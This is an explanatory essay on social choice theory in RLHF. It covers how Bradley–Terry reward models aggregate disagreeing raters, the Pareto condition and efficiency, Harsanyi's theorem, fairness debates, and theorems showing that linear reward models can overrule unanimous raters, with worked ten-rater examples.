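# Pareto efficiency and fairness in aggregating heterogeneous human feedback for AI training

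## Raters, reward models and what Pareto efficiency means

Companies train AI models partly on human judgment. They show people two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The people who make these comparisons are raters (papers also call them annotators, labelers or voters), and they disagree about things like how blunt an answer should be or whether the model should refuse a request. A developer who trains a single model on all their comparisons has to combine these conflicting preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, provides terms for describing how to combine them.

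The least demanding principle for aggregating preferences, which goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. Economists also call an outcome Pareto-efficient when nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Few people object to either idea, but a model can satisfy both and still serve a minority of its raters badly.

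### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard technique for training on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer teaches a pretrained language model, which can only continue text, to answer questions. Next, the developer collects comparisons from raters and uses them to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

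RLHF is now one of several training stages. In mathematics, for example, a program can check whether an answer is right, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Lambert places RLHF where no such check exists, in style and in subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters can disagree about these without any of them being wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of its early models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so ranking four responses gave six comparisons and ranking nine gave 36. The contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions, but they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the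 time. The researchers considered that rate quite high, and it may be for such open-ended work, but two raters still disagreed about the same pair more than a quarter of the time.

Fitting the reward model takes a little mathematics. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

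$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual comparisons as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big)\Big),$$

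where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ the one the rater passed over. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the preferred response already scores far higher, and a lot if it scores lower.

In the final step the developer trains the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution:

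$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability of producing the response, $\pi^*$ is the trained model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. This step uses the raters' feedback only through the scores, so any disagreements among raters have already been resolved.

### One score for people who disagree is a vote

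Suppose 70% of comparisons favour one response over another. Every rater might waver and pick that response seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten might always pick it while the other three never do. Both cases produce the same tally, and therefore the same loss and fitted scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this kind of fitting belongs to a tradition in which people make noisy guesses at a common truth. Averaging removes noise if the raters waver, but if they hold different values, it determines whose preferences prevail.

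*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an invented case. A company builds a chatbot for college applicants and asks its users, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gain slightly, but the poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college. The reward model never receives the raters' incomes, which explain the disagreement.

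So raters' comparisons work as votes, and the loss works as a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states more generally that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. For the Bradley–Terry loss, that rule is the Borda count, under idealised conditions. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the $m$ options and gives $m-1$ points to the top one, $m-2$ to the next, and so on down to zero. An option's Borda score is its total, or equivalently (after rescaling) how often a randomly drawn voter prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For a fixed prompt, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses by Borda score if the reward model can give each response any score and the comparisons are plentiful enough to reveal exactly what share of raters prefers each response to each other one. Halpern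 and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, derives a matching result for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Real training departs from those conditions. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) stresses that an election has a fixed list of candidates and full ballots, whereas each rater sees a small subset of the unlimited possible responses, and the reward model must then score responses nobody compared. *Aggregation* adds that annotation pipelines may show raters some kinds of response more often than others, which changes the implicit voting rule. Borda therefore describes an idealised version of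 standard training and is a useful guide to real training.

### Ten raters and four responses

In this example, ten raters, seven in a majority group and three in a minority group, judge four responses to one prompt. Each number is a utility, meaning how good the response is for each rater in that group.

| Response | Each of 7 majority raters | Each of 3 minority raters | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
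| A | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The majority ranks the responses A, C, D, B, and the minority ranks them B, C, D, A. Responses get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points from each rater, from first place to last. A gets three points from each of the seven majority raters and none from the minority, for a total of 21. C is second for all ten raters and gets 20. Standard training therefore favours A, which the minority ranks last.

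If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the scores are about 0.68 for A, 0.56 for C, −0.56 for D and −0.68 for B. Only the differences between scores matter. These scores do not match the raters' preferences well, because one number per response cannot represent two groups with opposed tastes. They imply a 53% chance that a rater prefers A to C, when 70% of the raters do, and a 75% chance that a rater prefers C to D, when all ten do.

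A's lead over C is small, but the last step of training can enlarge it. If the starting model produced all four responses equally often, the formula for the trained model gives A 76% of the time and C nearly all the rest when $\beta=10$, and A more than 99% of the time when $\beta=50$. Halpern and colleagues warn that choices that look minor in the scores can greatly change the model's behaviour.

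The training data doesn't include the raters' utilities, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. If the minority's utility for A changed from 1 to −1,000, every comparison and every score would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when information such as the rater's identity is missing, no method that uses only comparisons, whatever its loss function, can always recover which response has the highest average utility.

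A's win also depends on which other responses are in the pool, which is a separate problem from fairness. Suppose we add a fifth response, a paraphrase of D that every rater places just below D. Points now run from 4 to 0, and C overtakes A by 30 points to 28, although no rater has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-copies as a serious defect for language models, which generate paraphrases in bulk. Borda now also passes over A even though A still beats every other response head to head, by seven raters to three. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Among the original four, A wins three contests, C two, D one and B none, so the minority still gets its worst response.

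### The Pareto condition, efficient outcomes and the unanimity rule

The literature on AI training uses overlapping terms. Halpern and colleagues, for instance, use "unanimity" and "Pareto efficiency" for the same property of reward learning. It helps to distinguish between a requirement on rankings, a property of outcomes and a procedure for making decisions.

A preference profile is the list of every rater's ranking of the same responses. A method for turning preference profiles into a single ranking meets the Pareto condition if, whenever every rater prefers $x$ to $y$, the resulting ranking places $x$ above $y$. Ge and colleagues note that every standard voting method meets this condition. Borda does because a response that every rater places higher collects more points from every rater. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss also meets the condition when the scores are free, but it can fail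 to when the reward model has a restricted form.

The condition constrains very little in the example. The ten raters agree on only one of the six pairs, preferring C to D. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, and all 12 that place C above D satisfy the condition. Some of these put A first, and others put B first even though seven of the ten raters rank it last.

Researchers have adapted the condition to AI models in ways that change how much it requires. Dai and Fleisig extend it to responses that no rater has seen and to people who were never raters, which makes it much harder to verify. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states it for a model that assigns probabilities to responses: if everyone ranks $y$ above $y'$, the model must produce $y$ at least as often as $y'$. A model that produces A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each meets this condition, even though a quarter of the time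 it gives a response that all ten raters rank below C.

In economics, an outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative is better for some rater and worse for none. D is not efficient, because C gives each majority rater 7 instead of 6 and each minority rater 6 instead of 5. A and B are efficient, because every alternative to A is worse for the majority and every alternative to B is worse for the minority. C is also efficient, because A is worse for the minority, B is worse for the majority, and D is worse for everyone. So three of the four responses are efficient, including the worst one for each group.

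When some raters are indifferent, a ranking can meet the Pareto condition even though its top response is not efficient. Suppose a response E had utilities (10, 2). The majority would be indifferent between A and E and the minority would prefer E, so A would no longer be efficient. A ranking with A on top could still meet the Pareto condition, because the condition applies only where every rater has a strict preference.

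The unanimity rule is a procedure in which nothing changes unless everyone agrees, so each person holds a veto. Its result depends on the starting point. If the model starts with D, all ten raters will accept a switch to C, but the minority will veto a switch to A and the majority will veto a switch to B. After the switch to C, every further proposal fails. If the model starts with A, it stays there because the majority vetoes everything else. The Pareto condition gives nobody a veto. A ranking can satisfy it even if three raters strongly object to the top response, and standard training produces such a ranking here.

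Efficiency also doesn't require weighing one person against another. Moving from A to C would lower each majority rater's utility by 3 and raise each minority rater's by 5. Whether someone thinks that is a good trade depends on how they weigh seven people against three and whether they think the two groups' utilities share a scale. The efficiency test uses only each rater's own ordering of the options, so its result is the same on any scale. This makes efficiency easy to accept, but it also means that choosing among A, B and C requires a further principle, such as maximizing the sum of the utilities, their product or the lowest one.

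A developer whose model has settled on A can truthfully tell the three minority raters that the outcome is efficient, so no alternative would have helped them without making someone else worse off. The developer could have told the seven majority raters the same thing if the model had settled on B, so A's efficiency doesn't justify choosing it over B.

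## The case for Pareto efficiency, and what consent it can claim

Suppose a developer's aggregation method ranked D above C in the ten-rater example, even though all ten raters prefer C. Choosing D would leave every rater, in both the majority and the minority, one point worse off, so the developer couldn't defend it as a sacrifice by some raters for the sake of others. If the ranking exists to serve the raters' preferences, there is no one for whose sake to choose D. The main argument for the Pareto condition is that when a group follows a unanimous preference, no member can complain that it took somebody else's side.

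The condition also assumes very little. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, explains that many economists rely on Pareto's criterion because going beyond it means comparing one person's utility with another's, and people disagree about how to do that. The criterion needs some ethical assumptions too, but Buchanan and Tullock consider them weak enough to be widely accepted. They add that economists who stop at the criterion usually make no judgment about changes that fail it, rather than condemning them.

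Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory with an impossibility theorem in 1951, and when he revised the theorem in 1963 he made the Pareto condition one of its axioms. As Canidio (2026) states it in *Ordering by Unanimity*, no aggregation rule for three or more alternatives can meet the Pareto condition, avoid having a dictator, rank each pair without regard to the other alternatives, and always return a transitive order (one where $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ puts $x$ above $z$). Every rule must therefore give up at least one of these properties, and people rarely choose the Pareto condition. Canidio, who was designing a rule for ordering blockchain transactions, gave up independence from other alternatives. Borda gives up the same property, which is why a paraphrase of D could lift C past A. Every standard voting method keeps the Pareto condition, so a developer who breaks it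 departs from ordinary election practice.

### Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that the condition implies much more when people also have preferences over lotteries. Assume that each rater judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Assume that the group's preferences work the same way, and that whenever every rater finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the raters' utilities,

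$$W=\sum_i a_i u_i+b,\qquad a_i\ge 0.$$

The ten-rater example shows why. A coin toss between A and B gives each majority rater an expected utility of $(10+2)/2=6$ and each minority rater $(1+9)/2=5$, the same utilities they get from D. Every rater is indifferent between D and the coin toss, so the group must be indifferent too, and its utility for D must lie halfway between its utilities for A and B. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture. The group's utility can depend only on the list of the raters' expected utilities, and averaging two such lists must average the group's utilities for them. Only a weighted sum of the raters' utilities plus a constant has this property. The Pareto condition then rules out negative weights, because the group may not penalise an option for being better for someone.

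This result needs only modest assumptions, and it makes it hard for a developer to claim neutrality. If the developer's choices between lotteries are coherent and respect unanimity, they match some set of weights on the raters, whether or not anyone wrote the weights down.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose each majority rater has a weight of 1 and each minority rater has a weight of $w$. The totals are $70+3w$ for A, $14+27w$ for B, $49+18w$ for C and $42+15w$ for D. A wins if $w$ is below 1.4, C wins if $w$ is between 1.4 and about 3.9, and B wins above that. D never wins, so the theorem rules out only the response that efficiency had already ruled out. A developer could give each minority rater a thousandth of a majority rater's weight, choose A, and satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

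The weight can even be zero. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study a generalisation of Harsanyi's setting in which people are unsure of the probabilities. The Pareto condition again gives a weighted sum, and the weights need only be non-negative and not all zero. When people hold conflicting beliefs about the probabilities, the condition can force some weights to zero. A stricter condition, under which the group must prefer an option that is better for one person and worse for nobody, excludes zero but still permits a weight of one thousandth. Kurata and Nakamura call it unacceptable for society to have to ignore some individuals. Most people would agree, but that judgment is an additional principle about how much each person counts.

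If we double all of one rater's utilities and halve that rater's weight, every ranking of lotteries stays the same, so "equal weight" has no definite meaning until someone puts the raters' utilities on a common scale. Comparisons between responses don't provide that scale.

### Does fairness have to hurt everyone?

Harsanyi's theorem describes a group that respects unanimity. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argued that anyone who holds a non-welfarist principle must sometimes violate the Pareto condition by favouring an outcome that everyone likes less. A principle is non-welfarist if it gives weight to anything besides a policy's effects on people's utilities. Examples include the principles that rewards should follow merit, that the punishment should fit the crime, and that tax policy should treat people in equal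 positions equally.

To prove this, suppose a developer's ranking depends on something besides the raters' utilities. Then there are two outcomes that every rater finds equally good but the developer scores differently. For example, two answers to a political question might please all the raters equally, though only one gives both parties equal space. A developer who values balance for its own sake might score the balanced answer 10 and the lopsided one 9. If the lopsided answer is then delivered a little faster, every rater prefers it, because they all like speed. If the developer's score changes continuously with speed, a small enough improvement raises the lopsided answer's score only slightly, perhaps to 9.1. The developer still ranks the balanced answer first, even though all ten raters prefer the lopsided one.

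This argument works against a developer who cares about balance even when no rater does. If the raters themselves care about balance, it doesn't work, because balance is already part of their utilities. The argument also works against a rule that gives each user control over their own assistant regardless of what anyone prefers. Amartya Sen discovered this conflict between rights and unanimity in 1970.

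For minority raters, the reasons this argument still allows matter more than those it excludes. *Fairness versus Welfare* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2003) rejects giving notions of fairness independent weight, but makes an exception for "many purely distributive notions". Someone who prefers C to A because A leaves three people at 1 is looking only at utilities, so their principle is welfarist and the proof doesn't apply to it. A developer therefore can't cite Kaplow and Shavell in defence of A. Their argument limits the kinds of reasons that can be given for helping the minority, but it still allows the reason that the minority would be much worse off.

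Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment under the same title, accepted the result for a single society whose members have one fixed set of utility functions. They objected that social choice theorists mean something stronger by welfarism, namely that the same formula for combining utilities has to apply to every possible set of utility functions. A developer could meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one by giving minority raters a weight of 1 when the minority just likes longer answers, and a weight of 3 when earlier models had served the minority badly. Within each population, the developer ranks responses by utilities alone and never overrules a unanimous preference, but chooses the weights based on history, which is not information about utility. Ruling this out takes further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

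Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that they agreed but that the point was irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they had attacked use information other than utilities to judge the options *within* a given society. They also found the extra assumptions compelling. This seems right as a defence of their original attack. But the concession matters a great deal for aggregating raters, because Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and considerations of fairness can legitimately determine them without conflicting with unanimity.

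Howard Chang, one of the three commenters, had already described another way out in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), which treats fairness as a right that people may waive. His method starts with the fairest outcome, according to whatever principle of fairness one holds, and departs from it only if everyone prefers to. Suppose the principle selects D. All ten raters would give up D for C, so C ranks above D. The minority would not give up D for A, so D ranks above A. This method uses non-welfarist information and never contradicts a unanimous preference.

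This approach breaks one or both of the technical assumptions behind the proof. Rankings can change abruptly, so even the smallest saving can outweigh any amount of unfairness, which Kaplow and Shavell found objectionable. Chang answers that this happens only when everybody agrees to the trade. His ranking of two options can also depend on whether a third is feasible, and Kaplow and Shavell called such violations of independence absurd. AI developers would find it hard to make the same objection, because Borda rankings already depend on which other responses are in the pool. Adding a paraphrase can change a Borda ranking, and that is a much worse reason for a ranking to change than a difference in which options are feasible.

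### An efficient outcome and an improvement everyone accepts

None of these results shows that raters have agreed to anything. Efficiency can look like agreement because we define it using the same comparisons a person would make when deciding whether to consent.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The move from D to C is one, and all ten raters would accept it. A is efficient, which means only that no Pareto improvement leads away from it, so the minority can't get everyone to agree to leave it. No Pareto improvement leads to A either, because each of the other three responses is better for the minority, who would never have agreed to move from any of them to A.

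Buchanan and Tullock give the best account of what consent could add. Their argument concerns the costs that other people's decisions impose on a person. Economists had long studied such costs in private behaviour, such as a factory's smoke, and Buchanan and Tullock point out that majority voting imposes them too. A majority can force a decision on a minority that can neither prevent it nor claim compensation. In one of their examples, where many owners drill into a shared oil field, an owner with unusually modern equipment may favour collective limits on drilling and still lose out when the majority sets the quotas. Only a unanimity rule removes this risk completely. They argue that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort.

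A unanimity rule is less restrictive if we allow payments. The people living near the factory could agree to a tax that pays for equipment to reduce the smoke, and then the owners would have no reason to refuse. Suppose that a unit of utility in the ten-rater example is worth one dollar to everyone. Moving from C to A gains the seven majority raters 21 dollars in total and costs the three minority raters 15. The majority could pay the minority 15 dollars and keep 6, and all ten would accept A. If the model had started with A, the minority could offer at most 15 dollars for a switch to C, and the majority would need at least 21. The model produces A in both cases, but each minority rater ends up with the equivalent of at least 6 dollars if the model started with C, and 1 dollar if it started with A.

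Standard training includes no such payments. A contractor's wage pays for comparing responses and doesn't rise if the resulting model suits the contractor badly. When a developer moves a model from C to A, the majority's gains could cover the minority's losses, but the minority still bears them.

The same chapter has a better argument for A. Bargaining with everyone takes time and effort, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the group. People who don't yet know which side of future disputes they will be on might therefore agree unanimously to let a majority decide. Buchanan and Tullock think this agreement can be rational even though some later decisions will fail the Pareto test. Imagine a rater who expects to belong to the majority on 70% of prompts. This rater can expect $0.7\times10+0.3\times1=7.3$ per prompt if the model always gives responses like A, and 6.7 if it always gives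 responses like C. So the rater has a good reason to accept a procedure that leads to A, and can't fairly complain about losing on a particular prompt.

This argument assumes that the losers change from prompt to prompt. That may be roughly right if disagreements about humour, length and bluntness split the raters in different ways. But if the same three people lose each time because of their religion or dialect, they get 1 on every prompt when they could have had 6, and they never faced the gamble that was supposed to justify the rule.

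Giving every rater a veto would not necessarily protect the minority. Rae (1975) argued that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, and that the ideal misdirects constitutional theory. When people disagree, keeping things as they are is also a decision that goes against someone's will. A model has to respond somehow, and if it currently produces A, the veto leaves the minority with a response it never accepted. A unanimity rule lets everyone refuse changes, but it can't let everyone refuse the status quo, because someone always has to live with an outcome they would have refused.

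### Starting from equality

The starting point can gain some moral authority by being fair. John Rawls suggested an argument of this kind for economic inequality, and Brian Barry developed it. The argument starts from an equal distribution, on the grounds that nobody deserves more than anyone else. If paying talented people extra makes them produce so much more that even the poorest gain, everybody prefers the unequal distribution, so insisting on equality would harm the people it was meant to help. G. A. Cohen (1995) set out to rebut this argument but acknowledged that even egalitarians had often found it irresistible.

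Cohen objected that the comparison leaves out a third option. For example, a model might begin with a response that gives all ten raters 4, when a second response would give the majority 9 and the minority 5, and a third would give everyone 6. All ten would accept either alternative over the first, so unanimous acceptance doesn't settle which is better. The unequal response wins by default only if the equal one is unavailable, and Cohen asked why it would be. In the economic case, the reason is often that talented people won't work as hard without extra pay. That is their choice, and if nobody deserves more to begin with, it is strange to treat it as a fixed limit on what justice can demand. Thrasher and Hankins (2013) report that Cohen later claimed that freedom, equality and Pareto efficiency can all be achieved together.

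Cohen considered the Rawls–Barry argument inconsistent because it starts from equality on the grounds that nobody deserves more, then lets some people have more. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* defends the argument's consistency by treating the Pareto principles as conditions of individual rationality, grounded in self-interest. People who start out equal and look after their own interests would accept a change that benefits them all. The paper also argues that bargaining can't lead to Rawls's conclusion if each side exploits its ability to threaten the other.

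The ten-rater case doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Rawls and Barry, whose argument Cohen was attacking, defend inequalities that leave the worst-off better off than they would be under equality. That argument wouldn't justify A, which leaves the minority at 1 when the nearly equal D would give them 5.

Cohen's question about availability does carry over. An outcome is efficient relative to a set of alternatives, and in training the developer largely determines that set. A is efficient among the four responses. If someone wrote a response that gave the majority 10 and the minority 4, A would no longer be efficient, even though the raters' preferences hadn't changed. So telling someone that no alternative would have helped them without hurting someone else may just mean that nobody looked for one.

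### What counts as the starting point in training?

The obvious candidate is the reference model, which is the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The penalty for drifting from it gives nobody a veto, though it can look like respect for the status quo.

Suppose the reference model produces C 97% of the time and each of the other three responses 1%. With the Bradley–Terry scores from the example and $\beta=10$, the trained model produces A about 3% of the time. With $\beta=50$, it produces A roughly 80% of the time, and each minority rater's expected utility falls from about 6 to about 2. The minority would have blocked this change under a unanimity rule, but in training the reference model only limits it, and the developer chooses how much by setting $\beta$.

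Even a real veto would rule out little if the baseline were bad enough. A pretrained model that can only continue text may answer a question with more questions. If such a response is worth 0 to all ten raters, they would all accept a move from it to any of A, B, C or D, so each of the four would have unanimous consent. Nearly everyone prefers a trained assistant to a raw language model, but that preference gives developers no reason to choose one trained assistant over another.

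The currently deployed model is a more demanding baseline. Buchanan and Tullock suggest testing the claim that a policy benefits everyone by checking whether the policy wins general agreement. A developer could test each update this way by asking people in every group whether they prefer the new model to the old one. A switch from D to C would pass, but a switch from C to A would fail, and the developer would learn that the update benefits the majority at the minority's expense.

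A test like this leaves too much to the default. When all the applications with a stake in two transactions agree on their order, Canidio's rule for blockchains uses that order, unless such agreements form a cycle. An explicit default order settles everything else. The ten raters agree on only one of the six pairs of responses, so the default would settle the other five, including the choice between A and C. If the deployed model already produces A, the test will reject a switch to C, but it would also have rejected a switch to A if the model had produced C.

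## How trained reward models overrule unanimous raters, and the repairs

Standard reward model training can violate the Pareto condition. If all ten raters prefer C to D, every comparison between the two pushes C's score up and D's score down. C always ends up above D if the model can give each response any score, but D can end up on top if the model computes scores from a limited set of features.

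### One free score per response

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied free scores fitted under a broad class of statistical models of choice, including Bradley–Terry. They checked the scores against several conditions from social choice theory and found that the scores met the Pareto condition.

When raters have compared every pair and all ten prefer C to D, the scores that minimise the loss can't put D above C. If they did, swapping the two scores would lower the loss. The comparisons between C and D would fit better, and the comparisons of C and D with any other response, such as B, would fit no worse. This is because every rater who prefers D to B also prefers C to B, so C wins at least as many comparisons against B as D does.

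Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia also found that these models can violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority of raters on every pair, the aggregate must be that ranking. Their counterexample depends on raters comparing some pairs more often than others, but the ten-rater example shows that the problem can occur even when every pair is compared equally often. Seven of the ten raters share a ranking with A on top, so that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, but standard training puts C first once a paraphrase of D is added to the pool.

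That failure helped the minority, who get 6 from C and 1 from A. Under pairwise majority consistency, any bloc of like-minded raters with more than half the votes determines the whole ranking, however much the others lose. This requirement is far more open to dispute than the Pareto condition, and a reward model that violates it isn't necessarily unfair to anyone.

### Scores computed from features

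A real reward model can't store a separate score for every response, because it has to score responses that nobody has compared. One way to build such a model is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, which leaves a list of numbers describing each response, and then to learn a weight for each number. If $\phi(y)$ is the list of features for response $y$ and $\theta$ is the list of weights, the score is

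$$r_\theta(y)=\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle=\theta_1\phi_1(y)+\theta_2\phi_2(y)+\dots$$

Ge and colleagues analysed reward models of this linear form. They assumed that each rater's ranking also comes from some set of weights on the same features, so the reward model could reproduce any single rater's ranking perfectly. Its failures therefore don't come from an inability to represent an individual rater's preferences.

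The main theorem covers many loss functions besides Bradley–Terry. Each loss function assigns a penalty $\ell(t)$ when the response a rater passed over outscores the preferred one by $t$ points. For Bradley–Terry, $\ell(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$. The theorem requires $\inf_t \ell(t)<\ell(0)$, which means that some score gap has a lower penalty than a tie. Otherwise, giving every response a score of zero would be optimal, and training would produce no ranking. The theorem also requires $\ell$ to be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Convexity means that each extra point of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. For every such loss, there are raters and responses for which the best linear fit violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency.

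The proof starts with three responses and two features. For illustration, suppose the features are how blunt a response is and how well it cites its sources. Seven raters like both equally, so their weights are (1, 1). Three raters dislike bluntness and don't care about sources, so their weights are (−1, 0).

| Response | Bluntness | Sourcing | Each of 7 majority raters | Each of 3 minority raters | Fitted score |
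|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.15 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.58 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the responses P, Q, R and the minority ranks them R, Q, P, so raters split seven to three on every pair. The model has two weights and only two score gaps to fit, so its linear form doesn't restrict the fit yet. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at weights of about (0.58, 0), which put Q's score halfway between the other two.

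Seven raters like better sourcing and nobody dislikes it, but it gets a weight of zero because comparisons don't record strength of preference. Q is blunter and better sourced than R, and beats it seven to three. P is blunter than Q and equally well sourced, and beats it by the same margin. Better sourcing hasn't changed any votes, so the fit attributes the whole split to bluntness.

Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. P′ and Q′ are slightly less blunt than the originals, at (1.99, 1) and (0.99, 1). R′ is slightly less blunt and better sourced than R, at (−0.01, 0.02). The seven majority raters gain 0.02 from the better sourcing and lose 0.01 from the reduced bluntness, while the three minority raters gain 0.01 from the reduced bluntness, so all ten prefer R′ to R. They split seven to three on each of the other 14 pairs.

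If the copies were identical to the originals, each of the old comparisons would simply appear four times. There would also be three comparisons between identical responses, which have the same loss whatever the weights are. The best weights would therefore stay at (0.58, 0). Since the loss changes continuously as the copies move, small differences between copies and originals can only change the best weights slightly. Here they become about (0.56, 0.02). The score of R′ is then

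$$-0.01\times0.56+0.02\times0.02\approx-0.005,$$

and the score of R is 0. The reward model ranks R above R′ against the judgment of every rater.

The unanimous comparison raised the weight on sourcing from zero to 0.02. To rank R′ above R, that weight would have to exceed half the weight on bluntness, or about 0.28, and the model would then fit the disputed comparisons much worse. The result also breaks pairwise majority consistency, since seven raters share the ranking P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R and the model doesn't return it.

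With other losses, the best weight on sourcing may not be zero, so the general proof adjusts the share of raters in each group and the position of R′ to suit the loss. The published version has a small error because it lets R′ gain less in sourcing than it loses in bluntness, and raters with weights (1, 1) would not prefer such a response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) corrects the condition for those weights by requiring the gain to exceed the loss. The theorem still holds despite the error, because giving the majority raters a larger weight on sourcing restores unanimity without changing the rest of their ranking.

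R and R′ are almost the same response, so each rater loses only a hundredth of a point from this mistake. The same weights produce larger errors on responses outside the pool. A new response at (−1, 2), for example, would be much less blunt than R and much better sourced. Every rater would prefer it to R by a full point, but the reward model would score it about 0.52 below R. If the starting model produced the two equally often, training with $\beta=10$ would make R about 180 times as common as the new response.

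### Disagreement limits the score gaps

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, isolate the cause of these failures in an example with a single rater. Suppose the rater's weights are (0.5, 1) and the three responses are X at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.01, 0.01). The rater's utilities are 0.5 for X, 0.005 for Z and 0 for Y, so the rater ranks them X, Z, Y. We then fit a reward model to the rater's three comparisons, requiring its weight vector to have length 1, so that $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2=1$.

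| Weights | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.000, 0.004), the best fit | 1.000 | 0 | −0.010 | 1.322 |
| (0.707, 0.707), where Y and Z tie | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 1.495 |
| (0.447, 0.894), the rater's own direction | 0.447 | 0 | 0.004 | 1.681 |

The best fit ranks Y above Z, although the only rater prefers Z. The rater's own weights, scaled down to length 1, get all three comparisons right but have a much higher loss. X is far from both Y and Z, so turning the weights toward X makes two comparisons fit considerably better. Y and Z are so close together that no vector of length 1 can bring the loss on their comparison more than about 0.007 below its value at a tie. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the fixed length to a budget. The fit uses it where it reduces the loss most, which is on the comparisons with X.

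This problem would disappear without the limit on length. Multiplying the rater's own weights by 10,000 would give every preferred response a lead of at least 50 points and make the loss practically zero. Ordinary training often has no such explicit limit, but disagreement among raters produces one. If seven raters prefer one response and three prefer the other, the loss for that pair is lowest when the score gap is $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$. Widening the gap further raises the loss from the three raters more than it lowers the loss from the seven. When raters disagree about pairs that differ in every direction of the feature space, overly large weights in any direction raise the loss. Disputed comparisons can then outweigh a unanimous one if they are more numerous or involve more dissimilar responses.

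This explains why the failure requires several responses. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that when three responses don't lie on one line in feature space, the linear form can match any score gaps among them, so the swap argument applies and the Pareto condition holds. With a fourth response, the condition can fail. This also explains how the failure differs from majority rule. The seven majority raters outvote the minority over P and Q, but all ten raters agree about R and R′ and are overruled because of how they disagree about other responses.

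### Would a larger reward model fix it?

A linear reward model is crude, so a natural response is to use a more flexible one. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the raters linear and let the reward be any polynomial in the features up to degree $d$. For every $d$, they constructed a case that violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency, using two features, three raters and $d(d+1)+2$ responses (8 for degree 2, 112 for degree 10). The result requires a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, and the Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

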